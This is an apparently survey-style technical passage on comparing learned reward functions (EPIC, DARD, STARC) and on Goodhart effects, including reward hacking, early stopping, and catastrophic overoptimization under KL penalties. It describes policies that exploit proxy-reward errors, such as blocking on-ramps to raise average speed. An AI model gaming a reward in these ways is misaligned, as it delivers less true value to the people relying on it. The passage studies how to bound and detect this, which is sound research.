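The standard test of a learned reward function is to train a policy on it and measure the policy's true return (its total true reward). But a low return may result from poor training rather than the reward function, and a high return may not carry over to a different environment. For example, an agent whose reward function swaps the second-best and worst of three destinations still goes to the best one, but if the way there is blocked, it goes to the worst. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed comparing reward functions directly, using a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison).

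EPIC first removes shaping. It replaces each reward function $R$ with

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are independent draws from a fixed distribution over states and $A$ is a draw from a fixed distribution over actions. Suppose that shaping raises the potential of $s$ by 1. The reward for leaving $s$ falls by 1, but so does the average reward for leaving $s$, which the formula subtracts, and the two changes cancel. The term with $R(s',A,S')$ does the same for the potential of $s'$, and the last term removes a constant shift.

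The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two transformed functions over a chosen set of transitions, the coverage distribution. The EPIC distance is

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

which is 0 for perfect correlation and 1 for perfect anticorrelation. Correlation ignores scale, so the distance does too.

From now on, let $R_1$ be the true reward and $R_2$ the learned one, with $J_1$ and $J_2$ the corresponding values of a policy. If $\pi_1^*$ and $\pi_2^*$ are optimal policies for $R_1$ and $R_2$, Gleave and colleagues prove that

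$$J_1(\pi_1^*)-J_1(\pi_2^*)\;\le\;\frac{16\,K\,\|R_1\|_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2).$$

The constant $K$ is a coverage ratio. Neither optimal policy may make any transition, at any time step, more than $K$ times as often as that transition occurs in the coverage distribution.

The bound guarantees that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but its constants are large. With 32 states, 4 actions and uniform coverage, $K$ can be as high as 4,096. If every reward is 1 or −1, regret cannot exceed $2/(1-\gamma)$, and at this $K$ the bound is tighter than that limit only for distances below about 0.00003.

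In experiments, much larger distances were informative. Gleave and colleagues trained policies in a simulated maze, where a point has to travel around a wall to a goal, and compared several learned reward functions with the true one. Two of them came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward function from expert demonstrations. The table gives each function's EPIC distance from the true reward when the coverage distribution came from random actions, an expert policy, or a mixture of both.

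| Reward function | Random | Expert | Mixture | Return of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

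For the four learned functions, a low distance went with a high return. This also held in a second maze with the wall in a different place. The researchers designed the last function, Mirage, to make the method fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Random actions rarely lead there and the expert almost never goes there, so the distance was tiny under both of these coverage distributions, even though the trained policy was terrible. The mixture revealed the problem only because it happened to include the spot often enough. Mirage is like a reward model that overrates an answer the base policy hardly ever gives.

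### DARD and impossible transitions

In the first step of EPIC, $S$ and $S'$ are independent, so the formula averages over transitions that cannot happen, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward function has never seen such a transition in training, and its score for it is arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed a variant called DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which draws next states from the environment or a learned model of it:

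$$C_\tau(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\big],$$

where $S'$ is now a possible successor of $s$, and $S''$ a possible successor of $s'$. The shaping terms cancel as before, and the second step is the same correlation.

To test this, they wrote a reward function that equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and is noise on impossible ones. In a game of avoiding bouncing balls, its DARD distance from the true reward was 0 and its EPIC distance was 0.64. The policy trained on it did as well as any other.

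In a simulation of a robot arm reaching for a target, one reward function learned from reward labels led to a return of 82, and one learned from preferences led to a return of 33. With random actions for coverage, their EPIC distances were 0.182 and 0.165, which is the wrong order. Their DARD distances, 0.050 and 0.064, were in the right order, but the difference was too small to indicate that one policy was good and the other poor. Wulfe and colleagues also found DARD unreliable when all transitions available from a state have nearly the same reward, as in robotics with short time steps, because noise in the reward function then dominates the comparison.

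DARD comes without a regret bound. It also doesn't fully exclude impossible transitions, since in its last term $S''$ need not be a possible successor of $S'$. Skalse and colleagues give an example with three states that follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. In it, two reward functions that are zero on every possible transition but differ on impossible ones can have a positive DARD distance, although all policies are equally good under both.

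### The three steps of STARC

STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues designed to be zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment. Like EPIC and DARD, STARC distances are pseudometrics, so they obey the usual rules for distances except that two different functions may be at distance zero.

The first step, canonicalization, removes both shaping and redistribution. It must be a linear map $c$ that changes a reward function only by shaping and redistribution, and sends two functions to the same result exactly when they differ only in these ways. The most practical choice fixes some policy $\pi$, such as choosing actions at random, and computes

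$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim\tau(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')\big].$$

Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onward under $\pi$. The result measures how much better it is to take action $a$ in $s$ than to follow $\pi$. Averaging over $S'$ removes redistribution, and subtracting values removes shaping.

The next step, normalization, divides $c(R)$ by its norm. This can be the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values), or the difference between the highest and lowest value that any policy achieves. A function that is zero after canonicalization stays zero.

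The last step measures the distance between the two results, using any norm of their difference or any metric within constant factors of a norm.

For a single prompt, canonicalization with a uniformly random policy just subtracts the average score. For true rewards of (1, 0.9, 0) and scores of (1, 0.1, 0), the L2 norm gives the following values.

| Answer | True reward, centred and normalized | Score, centred and normalized |
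|---|---|---|
| A | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| C | −0.81 | −0.47 |

The absolute differences are 0.34, 0.68 and 0.34, and the L2 distance is 0.84. The maximum distance is 2, for functions that rank all policies in opposite ways, and uncorrelated functions are 1.41 apart. The distance here is therefore substantial, even though the pairwise accuracy is 100%. A perfect ranking keeps the distance below 1 when there are three answers, but with many answers the distance can approach 1.41, for instance when the true reward separates one terrible answer from the rest and the scores separate one excellent answer from the rest.

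### Upper and lower bounds on regret

Skalse and colleagues call a distance $d$ sound if there is a constant $U$ such that, for any reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ and any policies with $J_2(\pi_2)\ge J_2(\pi_1)$,

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\;\le\;U\,\Big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\Big)\,d(R_1,R_2).$$

Suppose a developer replaces $\pi_1$ with $\pi_2$ because $\pi_2$ scores at least as high under the learned reward. The left-hand side is the true value lost by switching. The bracket on the right is the range of true values that policies can achieve, so $U\,d$ limits the loss as a share of that range. Soundness covers every pair of policies, whereas Gleave and colleagues compared only optimal ones.

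A distance is complete if there is also a positive constant $L$ such that, for any $R_1$ and $R_2$, some pair of policies with $J_2(\pi_2)\ge J_2(\pi_1)$ satisfies

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\;\ge\;L\,\Big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\Big)\,d(R_1,R_2).$$

The distance $d$ must also be zero if all policies tie under both functions. Both constants may depend on the environment and the distance, but not on the reward functions. A small distance is therefore sufficient for low worst-case regret if $d$ is sound, and necessary for it if $d$ is complete. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete.

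For one prompt, the proof of soundness takes a line. Let $u$ and $v$ be the normalized true rewards and scores, and treat policies as lists of probabilities. Since $v\cdot(\pi_2-\pi_1)\ge0$,

$$u\cdot(\pi_1-\pi_2)\;\le\;(u-v)\cdot(\pi_1-\pi_2)\;\le\;\sqrt2\,d.$$

Multiplying by the size of the centred true reward, 0.78 in the example, undoes the normalization and gives a bound of 0.92. The actual worst case is a move from a policy that always answers B to one that answers A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time. Both policies have an average score of 0.1, but the true value falls from 0.9 to 0.1, a loss of 0.8, or 80% of the range.

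The general proof replaces the list of probabilities with a list of how often a policy makes each transition, with later transitions discounted. A policy's value is the dot product of this list and the rewards. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, and a STARC distance is equivalent to the angle between two directions.

The lower bound follows from this picture. Apart from dimensions in which all policies are the same, the achievable lists fill a solid region, so the region contains a small ball. We can pick two policies at opposite ends of this ball that have equal returns under $R_2$. If $R_1$ points in a different direction, their returns under $R_1$ differ, and the difference grows with the angle between $R_1$ and $R_2$.

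Let $w$ be the worst-case loss as a share of the range. If two distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ are both sound and complete, then $L_1d_1\le w\le U_2d_2$, so $d_1$ is at most $U_2/L_1$ times $d_2$. Swapping their roles bounds $d_2$ by a multiple of $d_1$. In a given environment, any two such distances therefore agree up to constant factors, and each is in effect a measure of worst-case regret. Pairwise accuracy is not related to worst-case regret in this way. Suppose a prompt has one terrible answer worth 0 and 99 good ones spread evenly between 0.999 and 1. A reward model that puts the terrible answer last but reverses the order of the others gets only 2% of pairs right, yet its distance from the true reward is about 0.006 and $w$ is at most 0.2%.

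### Why EPIC is not sound

Skalse and colleagues extend EPIC's regret bound to all pairs of policies, but they also prove that EPIC isn't sound in any environment. These results are compatible because they use different scales for regret. The EPIC bound uses the size of the reward function, $\|R_1\|_2$, while soundness requires the range of achievable values, which can be tiny even when the reward function is large.

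Suppose an environment tosses a fair coin after every action, and no action affects the coin. The true and learned rewards both give 1 for heads and −1 for tails. The true reward also adds 0.01 for one of two actions and subtracts 0.01 for the other, while the learned reward reverses these small terms. The coin adds the same expected amount to every policy's value, so the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, and optimizing the learned reward gives the maximum possible regret. But the coin also dominates the correlation between the rewards, which is 0.9998 with uniform coverage, so the EPIC distance is only 0.01. Shrinking the small terms brings this distance arbitrarily close to zero. A STARC distance first averages over the coin, which leaves only the small opposite terms. After L2 normalization, these are 2 apart, the maximum.

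It seems right to measure regret against the achievable range, since a loss of 0.02 per step matters if no policy could have gained more than that. EPIC isn't complete either, because Skalse and colleagues construct two reward functions that rank all policies identically in every environment but have a positive EPIC distance.

EPIC deliberately leaves out the environment, which can help when the environment changes. If a later version of the game let the agent influence the coin, the two reward functions would agree about nearly everything that mattered. Gleave and colleagues also point out that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment, because in some environments actions have no effect and regret is always zero. STARC avoids this limitation by fixing the environment in advance, so its guarantee no longer holds if the environment changes. A developer who expects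 a change can recompute the distance for the new environment.

### The size of the constants

Skalse and colleagues describe STARC as essentially a complete answer to the question of how to measure the distance between reward functions. The answer is complete only up to the constants $U$ and $L$, which can be enormous in large problems. Suppose a prompt has a million possible answers, half worth 1 and half worth 0, and the reward model scores them all correctly except for one worthless answer, which it scores slightly above all the others. With L2 norms, the distance is about 0.002. A policy that maximizes the reward model always returns that worthless answer, so its regret is the full range of the true reward. $U$ must therefore be about 500 or more here, and it grows with the square root of the number of answers.

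We could instead normalize by the range of achievable values and measure the largest difference on any single answer. The constant $U$ is then at most 2 for a single prompt with any number of answers, and the distance in the example is about 1. But to compute this distance, we have to find the answer with the largest error among a million, and random sampling will usually miss it. So two distances that are equivalent under the theorem can differ by a factor of 500, and the more informative one is much harder to estimate.

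Limiting how far policies may stray from the base policy helps, as it does for squared error. For one prompt, let $d$ be the L2 distance with each answer weighted by its probability under the base policy, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the true reward over that policy's answers. The Cauchy-Schwarz argument that leads to the coverage coefficient $C^\pi$ then gives, for any exchange that doesn't lower the average score,

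$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\;\le\;\sigma\,d\,\Big(\sqrt{C^{\pi_1}}+\sqrt{C^{\pi_2}}\Big).$$

If the base policy gives the million answers equally often, and both policies have coverage coefficients of at most 100, the loss is at most 0.02. This bound has $\sigma d$ where the squared-error bound has $\varepsilon$, so a wrong scale in the reward model no longer loosens it. Errors on rare answers can still cause as much loss as before.

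### Tests in random environments and with a robot arm

To test how well the distances track regret, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. In each, they drew pairs of random reward functions and moved from one to the other in 16 steps, which produced 49,152 pairs with varying degrees of similarity. For each pair, they computed the regret under each function of the policy that is optimal for the other, as a share of the achievable range. They then correlated this regret with 223 pseudometrics (including the regret itself), built from different combinations of the three construction steps.

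The original EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, and the original DARD had 0.782. STARC reached 0.856 with L2 norms in the last two steps and 0.873 with L1 norms. When both used the same norms, STARC's canonicalization beat EPIC's in 40 of 42 combinations.

STARC's lead looks smaller in the full results. The next table holds the norms fixed and varies only the first step. In the last column, the final distance weights each transition by its probability, so impossible transitions don't count.

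| First step | L2, then L2 | L1, then weighted L1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.515 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.819 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| Subtracting values, without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.876 |
| STARC | 0.856 | 0.873 |

The distance with the highest correlation in the experiment, 0.876, is outside the STARC family and removes shaping but not redistribution. Skalse and colleagues suggest that weighting by probability has much the same effect as removing redistribution. If so, most of STARC's advantage over DARD comes from ignoring impossible transitions, which a simpler method can also do. Skipping normalization was far more harmful than failing to remove redistribution, since no distance without normalization had a correlation above 0.34.

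In a further experiment, the researchers estimated one STARC distance for the simulated robot arm, where states are continuous and a neural network has to approximate $V^\pi$. They compared the true reward with four others.

| Reward function | Estimated distance | Exact distance, where known |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
| True reward plus a second, less important target | 1.26 | |
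| Random | 1.38 | |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 | 2 |

The order is as expected, but the estimated distance to an equivalent reward function is 0.9 instead of 0. This error is larger than the distance of 0.84 in the example with answers A, B and C. Skalse and colleagues attribute it to noise, which can only add to a sum of absolute values. That doesn't explain why the estimate for the negated reward is too low. Independent noise in the estimates for the two functions would shrink their correlation toward zero and move every distance toward 1.41, which would explain both errors. Either way, such estimates can rank reward functions but are too inaccurate to use in a regret bound.

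### Limits for judging reward models

All these distances require the true reward, which is rarely available outside benchmarks, as Gleave and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest two substitutes. A benchmark's creators could train one very good reward model on a large dataset and measure other models' distances from it. By the triangle inequality, a model's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from this substitute plus the substitute's distance from the true reward, but that second distance is unknown. Alternatively, developers could train reward models by several methods and trust the largest group that agree, but this fails if all of them learned from labels with the same bias.

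Theorists can work around the problem by proving statements that hold for every possible true reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) do this with STARC distances in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They study how wrong a model of human behaviour can be before the reward function inferred from that behaviour is also badly wrong.

In experiments with a simulated true reward, the distance is easy to estimate for a language model. One samples answers to each prompt, subtracts each reward function's average for that prompt from its scores, and correlates the results across all prompts. This requires no more data than measuring pairwise accuracy on the same samples, and it also accounts for the size of the reward gaps between answers. Like accuracy, it misses errors on answers outside the sample.

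The STARC proofs assume finitely many states and actions. Language models with a length limit satisfy this, but they have so many possible answers that a bound is useless if its constants grow with that number. Gleave and colleagues give a version of the EPIC bound for continuous spaces, which requires reward functions to change smoothly. Extending the STARC theorems to continuous spaces is still an open problem.

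The regret in these theorems is also a worst case over all policies, including ones that no training run would produce. In the example with A, B and C, a policy that maximizes the scores has no regret, but the worst exchange loses 80% of the range. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of regret fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one might permit more lenient distances. A large distance therefore means that regret could be high under some restriction on the policy, but a particular training method may have far lower regret.

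Two equivalent reward functions, at distance zero from each other, can still produce policies with different returns, because a policy can learn faster from one than from the other. In the bouncing-balls game of Wulfe and colleagues, policies trained on the true reward achieved an average return of 9.6, while policies trained on a shaped version at distance zero achieved 12.0.

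## Goodhart effects: how regret changes with optimization pressure

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". As a policy is optimized harder against a proxy reward model, its true reward first rises, because the proxy and the true reward agree about the early improvements. Later gains in score come from the proxy's errors, and the true reward falls. Regret against a fixed comparison policy therefore falls to a minimum and then rises, so a developer who can't improve the reward model can still limit regret by choosing when to stop optimizing. The STARC bounds cover all pairs of policies at once and don't describe how regret changes during optimization.

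### How often the true reward falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for this curve in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated ones with up to 512 states. In each environment they drew a true reward at random and blended it with another random reward function to get ten proxies at different distances from the true reward. They then computed policies for each proxy at many levels of optimization pressure, from low pressure, where the policy acts almost at random, to full pressure, where it is optimal for the proxy.

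The normalized drop height measures the fall in true reward. It is the highest true value at any level of pressure minus the true value at full pressure, after rescaling the true reward so that the worst policy has value 0 and the best has value 1. (The paper's printed formula has the opposite sign.) The drop height was positive in 19.3% of 30,400 runs.

The 19.3% figure counts every drop, however small. In separate runs on random environments, the average drop estimated by a linear fit was only 0.3% of the range for agents that care about immediate reward alone and 1% for the most far-sighted ones (apparently counting the many runs without a drop). The figure also depends on how the researchers made the proxies, and a random blend may err quite differently from a reward model trained on comparisons. The differences between runs are probably more informative. Proxies further from the true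 reward had larger drops and earlier peaks. The number of states made no clear difference.

### Why the path turns

The explanation builds on the geometric picture from the STARC proofs. Each policy is again a point in a solid region with flat walls. Here the point's coordinates are the policy's visit frequencies, or how often it takes each action in each state. Karwowski and colleagues use steepest ascent, which always moves through this region in the direction that raises the score fastest.

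For a single prompt with three answers, the region of possible policies is a triangle, and each side consists of the policies that never give one particular answer.

| Answer | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the policy starts with equal probabilities, which give a true value of 0.5. Steepest ascent raises the probabilities of A and B and lowers that of C until it reaches zero. The policy then gives A 47% of the time and B 53%, and its true value is 0.74. After that, the score can rise only if B replaces A, so the policy shifts toward B until it always gives B, and its true value falls back to 0.5.

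In general, let $\theta$ be the angle between the true reward and the proxy, after removing the parts of both that no policy can influence. (Skalse and colleagues' results apply to this angle because it is equivalent to a STARC distance.) Until the path reaches a wall, it runs parallel to the proxy, so the true reward rises if $\theta$ is below 90°. At a wall, the path continues along the component of the proxy parallel to the wall. The true reward can then fall only if $\theta$ is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the wall. In the example, $\theta$ is 35° and the other angle is 5°.

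The true reward therefore falls less often when the proxy is close to it. The proxy score also rises more slowly per unit of distance after each turn, so later stretches of the path are riskier. But real training methods only roughly follow steepest ascent, so this account explains the shape of the curve better than it predicts where a given run will peak.

### Stopping before the fall

Suppose a developer knows only that the angle is at most $\theta$. Let $J_2$ be a policy's value under the proxy $R_2$, $\mu_i$ the visit frequencies after step $i$, and $\|R_2\|$ the length of the proxy after the same removal. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the next step would lower the true reward for at least one true reward within this angle exactly when

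$$\frac{J_2(\pi_{i+1})-J_2(\pi_i)}{\|\mu_{i+1}-\mu_i\|}<\sin(\theta)\,\|R_2\|.$$

The left-hand side is the gain in score per unit of distance. If the step makes an angle $\psi$ with the proxy, the least favourable true reward makes an angle of $\psi+\theta$ with the step, and the step lowers it when this sum exceeds 90°. The early-stopping rule halts training the first time the inequality holds. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality reversed.)

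With $\theta=35°$ in the example, the threshold is 0.58 times the length of the proxy. The score rises at 1.0 times this length on the way to the wall and at 0.09 times along it, so the rule stops at the wall, where the true value peaks at 0.74. If the true rewards of A and B were swapped, the angle would be 25°. The developer cannot rule this out, so the rule would still stop at the wall. The true value there would be 0.76, and further training would have raised it to 1.

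Under steepest ascent, no other policy is certain to be better than the one at the stopping point. Moving toward any other policy raises the score no faster than the step the rule rejected, so some true reward within the angle would fall. The paper also claims that the stopping point has the highest worst-case true reward on the path, but this does not follow in general, because the true reward that is about to fall need not be the one under which the policy does worst. A further proposition avoids this problem by maximizing, over all policies, the score minus a penalty, proportional to $\tan\theta$, on the part of the visit frequencies perpendicular to the proxy.

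The regret bound for early stopping is weak. For reward functions of length 1, it limits the regret after $n$ steps to

$$\text{diameter of the region}-\|\mu_n-\mu_0\|\cos\theta.$$

The diameter limits how much true reward there was to gain, and the second term is the gain so far. At the stopping point in the example, the bound is 0.76 in the original units, while the actual regret is 0.26. The bound can be above zero even for a perfect proxy, whereas the STARC bounds are zero in that case. The proof covers only the path up to the first wall, because the true gain can be smaller than $\|\mu_n-\mu_0\|\cos\theta$ after the path turns.

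In the experiments, the rule prevented a drop in every run, but it often gave up a lot of reward. The table shows the true reward lost compared with full optimization, averaged over the two training methods.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random environments | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 21% | 9% |
| Grids | 30% | 21% |
| Grids with a penalty-free path | 41% | 37% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 43% |

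In most runs reward never dropped, so stopping early could only reduce it. Among the runs with a drop, a rough linear fit suggests that stopping early helped only when the drop exceeded about a fifth of the range. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the method for cases where avoiding a drop is essential.

Pairwise accuracy does not determine the angle that the rule needs. For example, with true rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 and scores of 1, 0.1 and 0, the angle is 50° even though the accuracy is 100%. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, but a developer who underestimates it may get no protection from the rule. For a language model, the angle also weights every possible answer equally, including the vast number of gibberish strings the policy will never produce.

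### A bound from the correlation under the base policy

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the base policy's own probabilities as the weights. It calls a reward function a correlated proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive over the base policy's answers, and it defines reward hacking as ending up with less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed correlates with short commutes under ordinary human driving, but a policy that maximizes it blocks the motorway's on-ramps, so that traffic already on the motorway flows freely while the other cars wait indefinitely.

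For the derivation, standardize both functions by subtracting their averages under the base policy and dividing by their standard deviations. Call the results $z$ for the true reward and $\hat z$ for the proxy. Let $G$ and $\hat G$ be their averages under a new policy $\pi$, which are its true gain and its proxy gain over the base policy. The difference $\hat z-rz$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of $1-r^2$ under the base policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its average under $\pi$ is at most

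$$\hat G-rG\;\le\;\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2},\qquad \chi^2=C^\pi-1,$$

where $C^\pi$ is the coverage coefficient. Rearranging gives the theorem:

$$G\;\ge\;\frac{\hat G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

When $r=0.9$ and the chi-squared divergence is 4, a proxy gain of 1.5 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of about 0.70. If the divergence rises to 25 with the same $r$, the proxy gain must exceed about 2.2 to guarantee any true gain.

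The guarantee can itself follow a Goodhart curve, first improving and then worsening as optimization pressure increases. The next table shows the theorem's guarantee for best-of-N with $r=0.9$ and normally distributed scores. The last column gives the actual gain if the true reward and the scores are also jointly normal.

| N | $\chi^2$ | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if jointly normal |
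|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.03 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.54 | 0.71 | 1.38 |
| 50 | 24 | 2.25 | 0.11 | 2.02 |
| 100 | 49 | 2.51 | −0.61 | 2.26 |

The proxy gain grows slowly with N, while $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ grows roughly as $\sqrt N$. The guarantee vanishes before N reaches 60, but in the normal case the true reward keeps rising. A developer who stops increasing N when the guarantee peaks may therefore give up a lot of true reward, as with early stopping.

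Splitting the true reward instead of the proxy gives a slightly better bound, by an elementary calculation that is not in the paper. The part $z-r\hat z$ is uncorrelated with the proxy, so the share of the policy's movement that produced the proxy gain cannot affect it. This leaves

$$G\;\ge\;r\hat G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)(\chi^2-\hat G^2)}.$$

In the case with a divergence of 4, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.70 to 0.77. Both bounds reach zero when $\hat G=\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. This is the same threshold as Karwowski and colleagues', with $r$ as the cosine of the angle and $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ as the distance travelled.

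The theorem compares the new policy with the base policy. Bounding regret against the best policy requires knowing the base policy's regret and subtracting the guaranteed gain from it. The resulting bound helps little if the base policy is far from optimal. For every $r$ strictly between 0 and 1, the paper also constructs a problem in which some policy improves both rewards, but the guaranteed gain is zero or negative for every policy that the base policy covers.

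High accuracy and high $r$ do not imply each other, as the examples for STARC distances showed. However, if the squared error is at most $\epsilon$ times the variance of the true reward, then $r\ge1-\epsilon$. When answers are pooled across prompts, a reward model that only recognizes easy prompts may have a high correlation without distinguishing good answers from bad. Subtracting each prompt's average from both reward functions removes this effect and leaves the gains unchanged.

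*Correlated Proxies* also tested its recommendation to penalize $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ instead of the KL divergence. The researchers used a large reward model as the true reward and trained a language model on a smaller one. The true reward started at 16.37 and fell to 9.16 without a penalty, but rose to 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty. The difference between the penalties is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, and the researchers chose each penalty's strength using the true reward.

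The paper found larger effects in tasks with many steps, where it matters whether the penalty applies to the policy's choice of actions or to its visit frequencies. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, slightly lowering each insulin dose barely changes the choice of actions, but over many doses it leads to dangerous glucose levels. Penalties on visit frequencies improved on the base policy there, but penalties on the choice of actions did not. For a language model that gives one answer per prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

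### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Most developers use a KL penalty, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows when it fails completely. In its model, the score is the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ eventually falls more slowly than $\exp(-tx)$ for every $t>0$. If the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, for any score level and any positive KL limit, some policy has an average score above that level and a KL divergence below that limit.

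The construction assigns a total probability of about $c/t$ to answers that score above a high threshold $t$. Because each of these answers scores more than $t$, together they raise the average score by roughly $c$ or more, even though the policy rarely gives them. The KL divergence is at most about $(c/t)\log(1/q)$, where $q$ is the probability that the base policy's answer scores above $t$. For a heavy tail, $\log(1/q)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero as the threshold rises.

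Suppose the base policy's answers score above $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for every $x\ge1$. One answer in a trillion then scores above 10,000. A policy that gives such answers once in a thousand, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, raises the average score from 1.5 to 16.5. Its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.02, about a tenth of that for best-of-2 sampling. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, its average changes by at most about 0.001. If the base policy's scores were instead exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, the same increase in average score would require a KL divergence of at least 12.

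If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy's gain in true reward approaches zero as its KL divergence does. So the score can grow without limit while the true reward stays near its starting value, which the paper calls catastrophic Goodhart. The penalized objective then has no maximum, however strong the penalty, because the score can always grow faster than the penalty. But the theorem only proves that such policies exist, and training might find others with a high KL divergence and a high true reward. The paper argues, only informally, that failure is more likely when developers hold the KL divergence near a fixed target.

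A chi-squared penalty would react very differently to the policy in the example, whose coverage coefficient is about a million. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the gain in average score is at most the standard deviation of the scores times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. If the variance is finite, as it is here, the gain must therefore go to zero as the divergence does. If the variance is infinite, this argument fails and the correlation $r$ is undefined.

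Pairwise accuracy does not measure how heavy the tails of the scores are, because any increasing transformation of the scores leaves accuracy unchanged. Taking the logarithm of the scores in the example would turn their heavy tail into an exponential one. Clipping the scores would also make them light-tailed, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* warns that this can backfire when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. For instance, a stock-trading agent trained on clipped profits would ignore the largest losses.

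To see which case applies in practice, the paper sampled 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores were approximately normal. Results for random token strings were less clear, so the paper also searched directly for high-scoring strings. The best one was so improbable under the language model that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from that model and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This makes catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for that reward model, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings.

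### Light tails and dependent errors

With light tails, the outcome depends on how the errors relate to the true reward. If they are independent over the base policy's answers, the KL-optimal policy multiplies each probability by $\exp(r^*/\lambda)\exp(h/\lambda)$, where $h$ is the error. The two factors don't interact, so the policy's true reward has exactly the distribution that training on the true reward with the same $\lambda$ would have produced. Independent errors therefore cause no regret against that policy, though they use up additional KL divergence. The paper concludes that the true reward grows without limit as $\lambda$ goes to zero, if the base policy can produce arbitrarily good answers. (For the optimal policy to exist at every $\lambda$, the tails must be lighter than any exponential, as normal tails are.)

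Selecting answers above a score threshold works similarly. If the score is the sum of the true reward and an independent error, both standard normal, answers that score 10 have an average true reward of 5. If the error is heavy-tailed instead, a very high score almost always comes from an extreme error, so the average true reward of the selected answers approaches the base policy's average as the threshold rises.

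Dependence can spoil this even when the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. In a counterexample from the paper, the true reward is standard normal. The scores are exact except for mediocre answers, those with true rewards between −1 and 1, whose scores have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers, and the true reward of the selected answers approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among mediocre answers the best ones need the smallest errors to pass a high threshold.)

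A small change to this example produces a full Goodhart curve. Half of the base policy's answers now have standard normal true rewards and scores equal to those rewards. The other half all have a true reward of 0, and their scores are normal with a standard deviation of 2. The average true reward is 0 without selection, 0.52 among answers that score above 1, 0.30 among those above 2, and 0.07 among those above 3.

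The reward model in this example has an accuracy of 77% on pairs whose true rewards differ. A reward model with independent normal errors and a correlation of 0.74 with a normally distributed true reward has the same accuracy, but raising the threshold always improves the answers it selects. The tails are light in both cases, so checking the distribution of scores would not distinguish the two models either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that dependence between the error and the true reward, as in this example, explains why experimenters find overoptimization in reward models whose scores look light-tailed. A developer would have to measure the true reward of high-scoring answers directly, because the ordinary pairs used to measure accuracy include very few of them.

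## Reward variance and the speed of training

A policy's regret also depends on how fast it improves during training, because training often ends long before the policy reaches the optimum. Policy gradient methods are slow when the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers that the policy is likely to produce. This can happen even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly.

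### Why close scores make the gradient small

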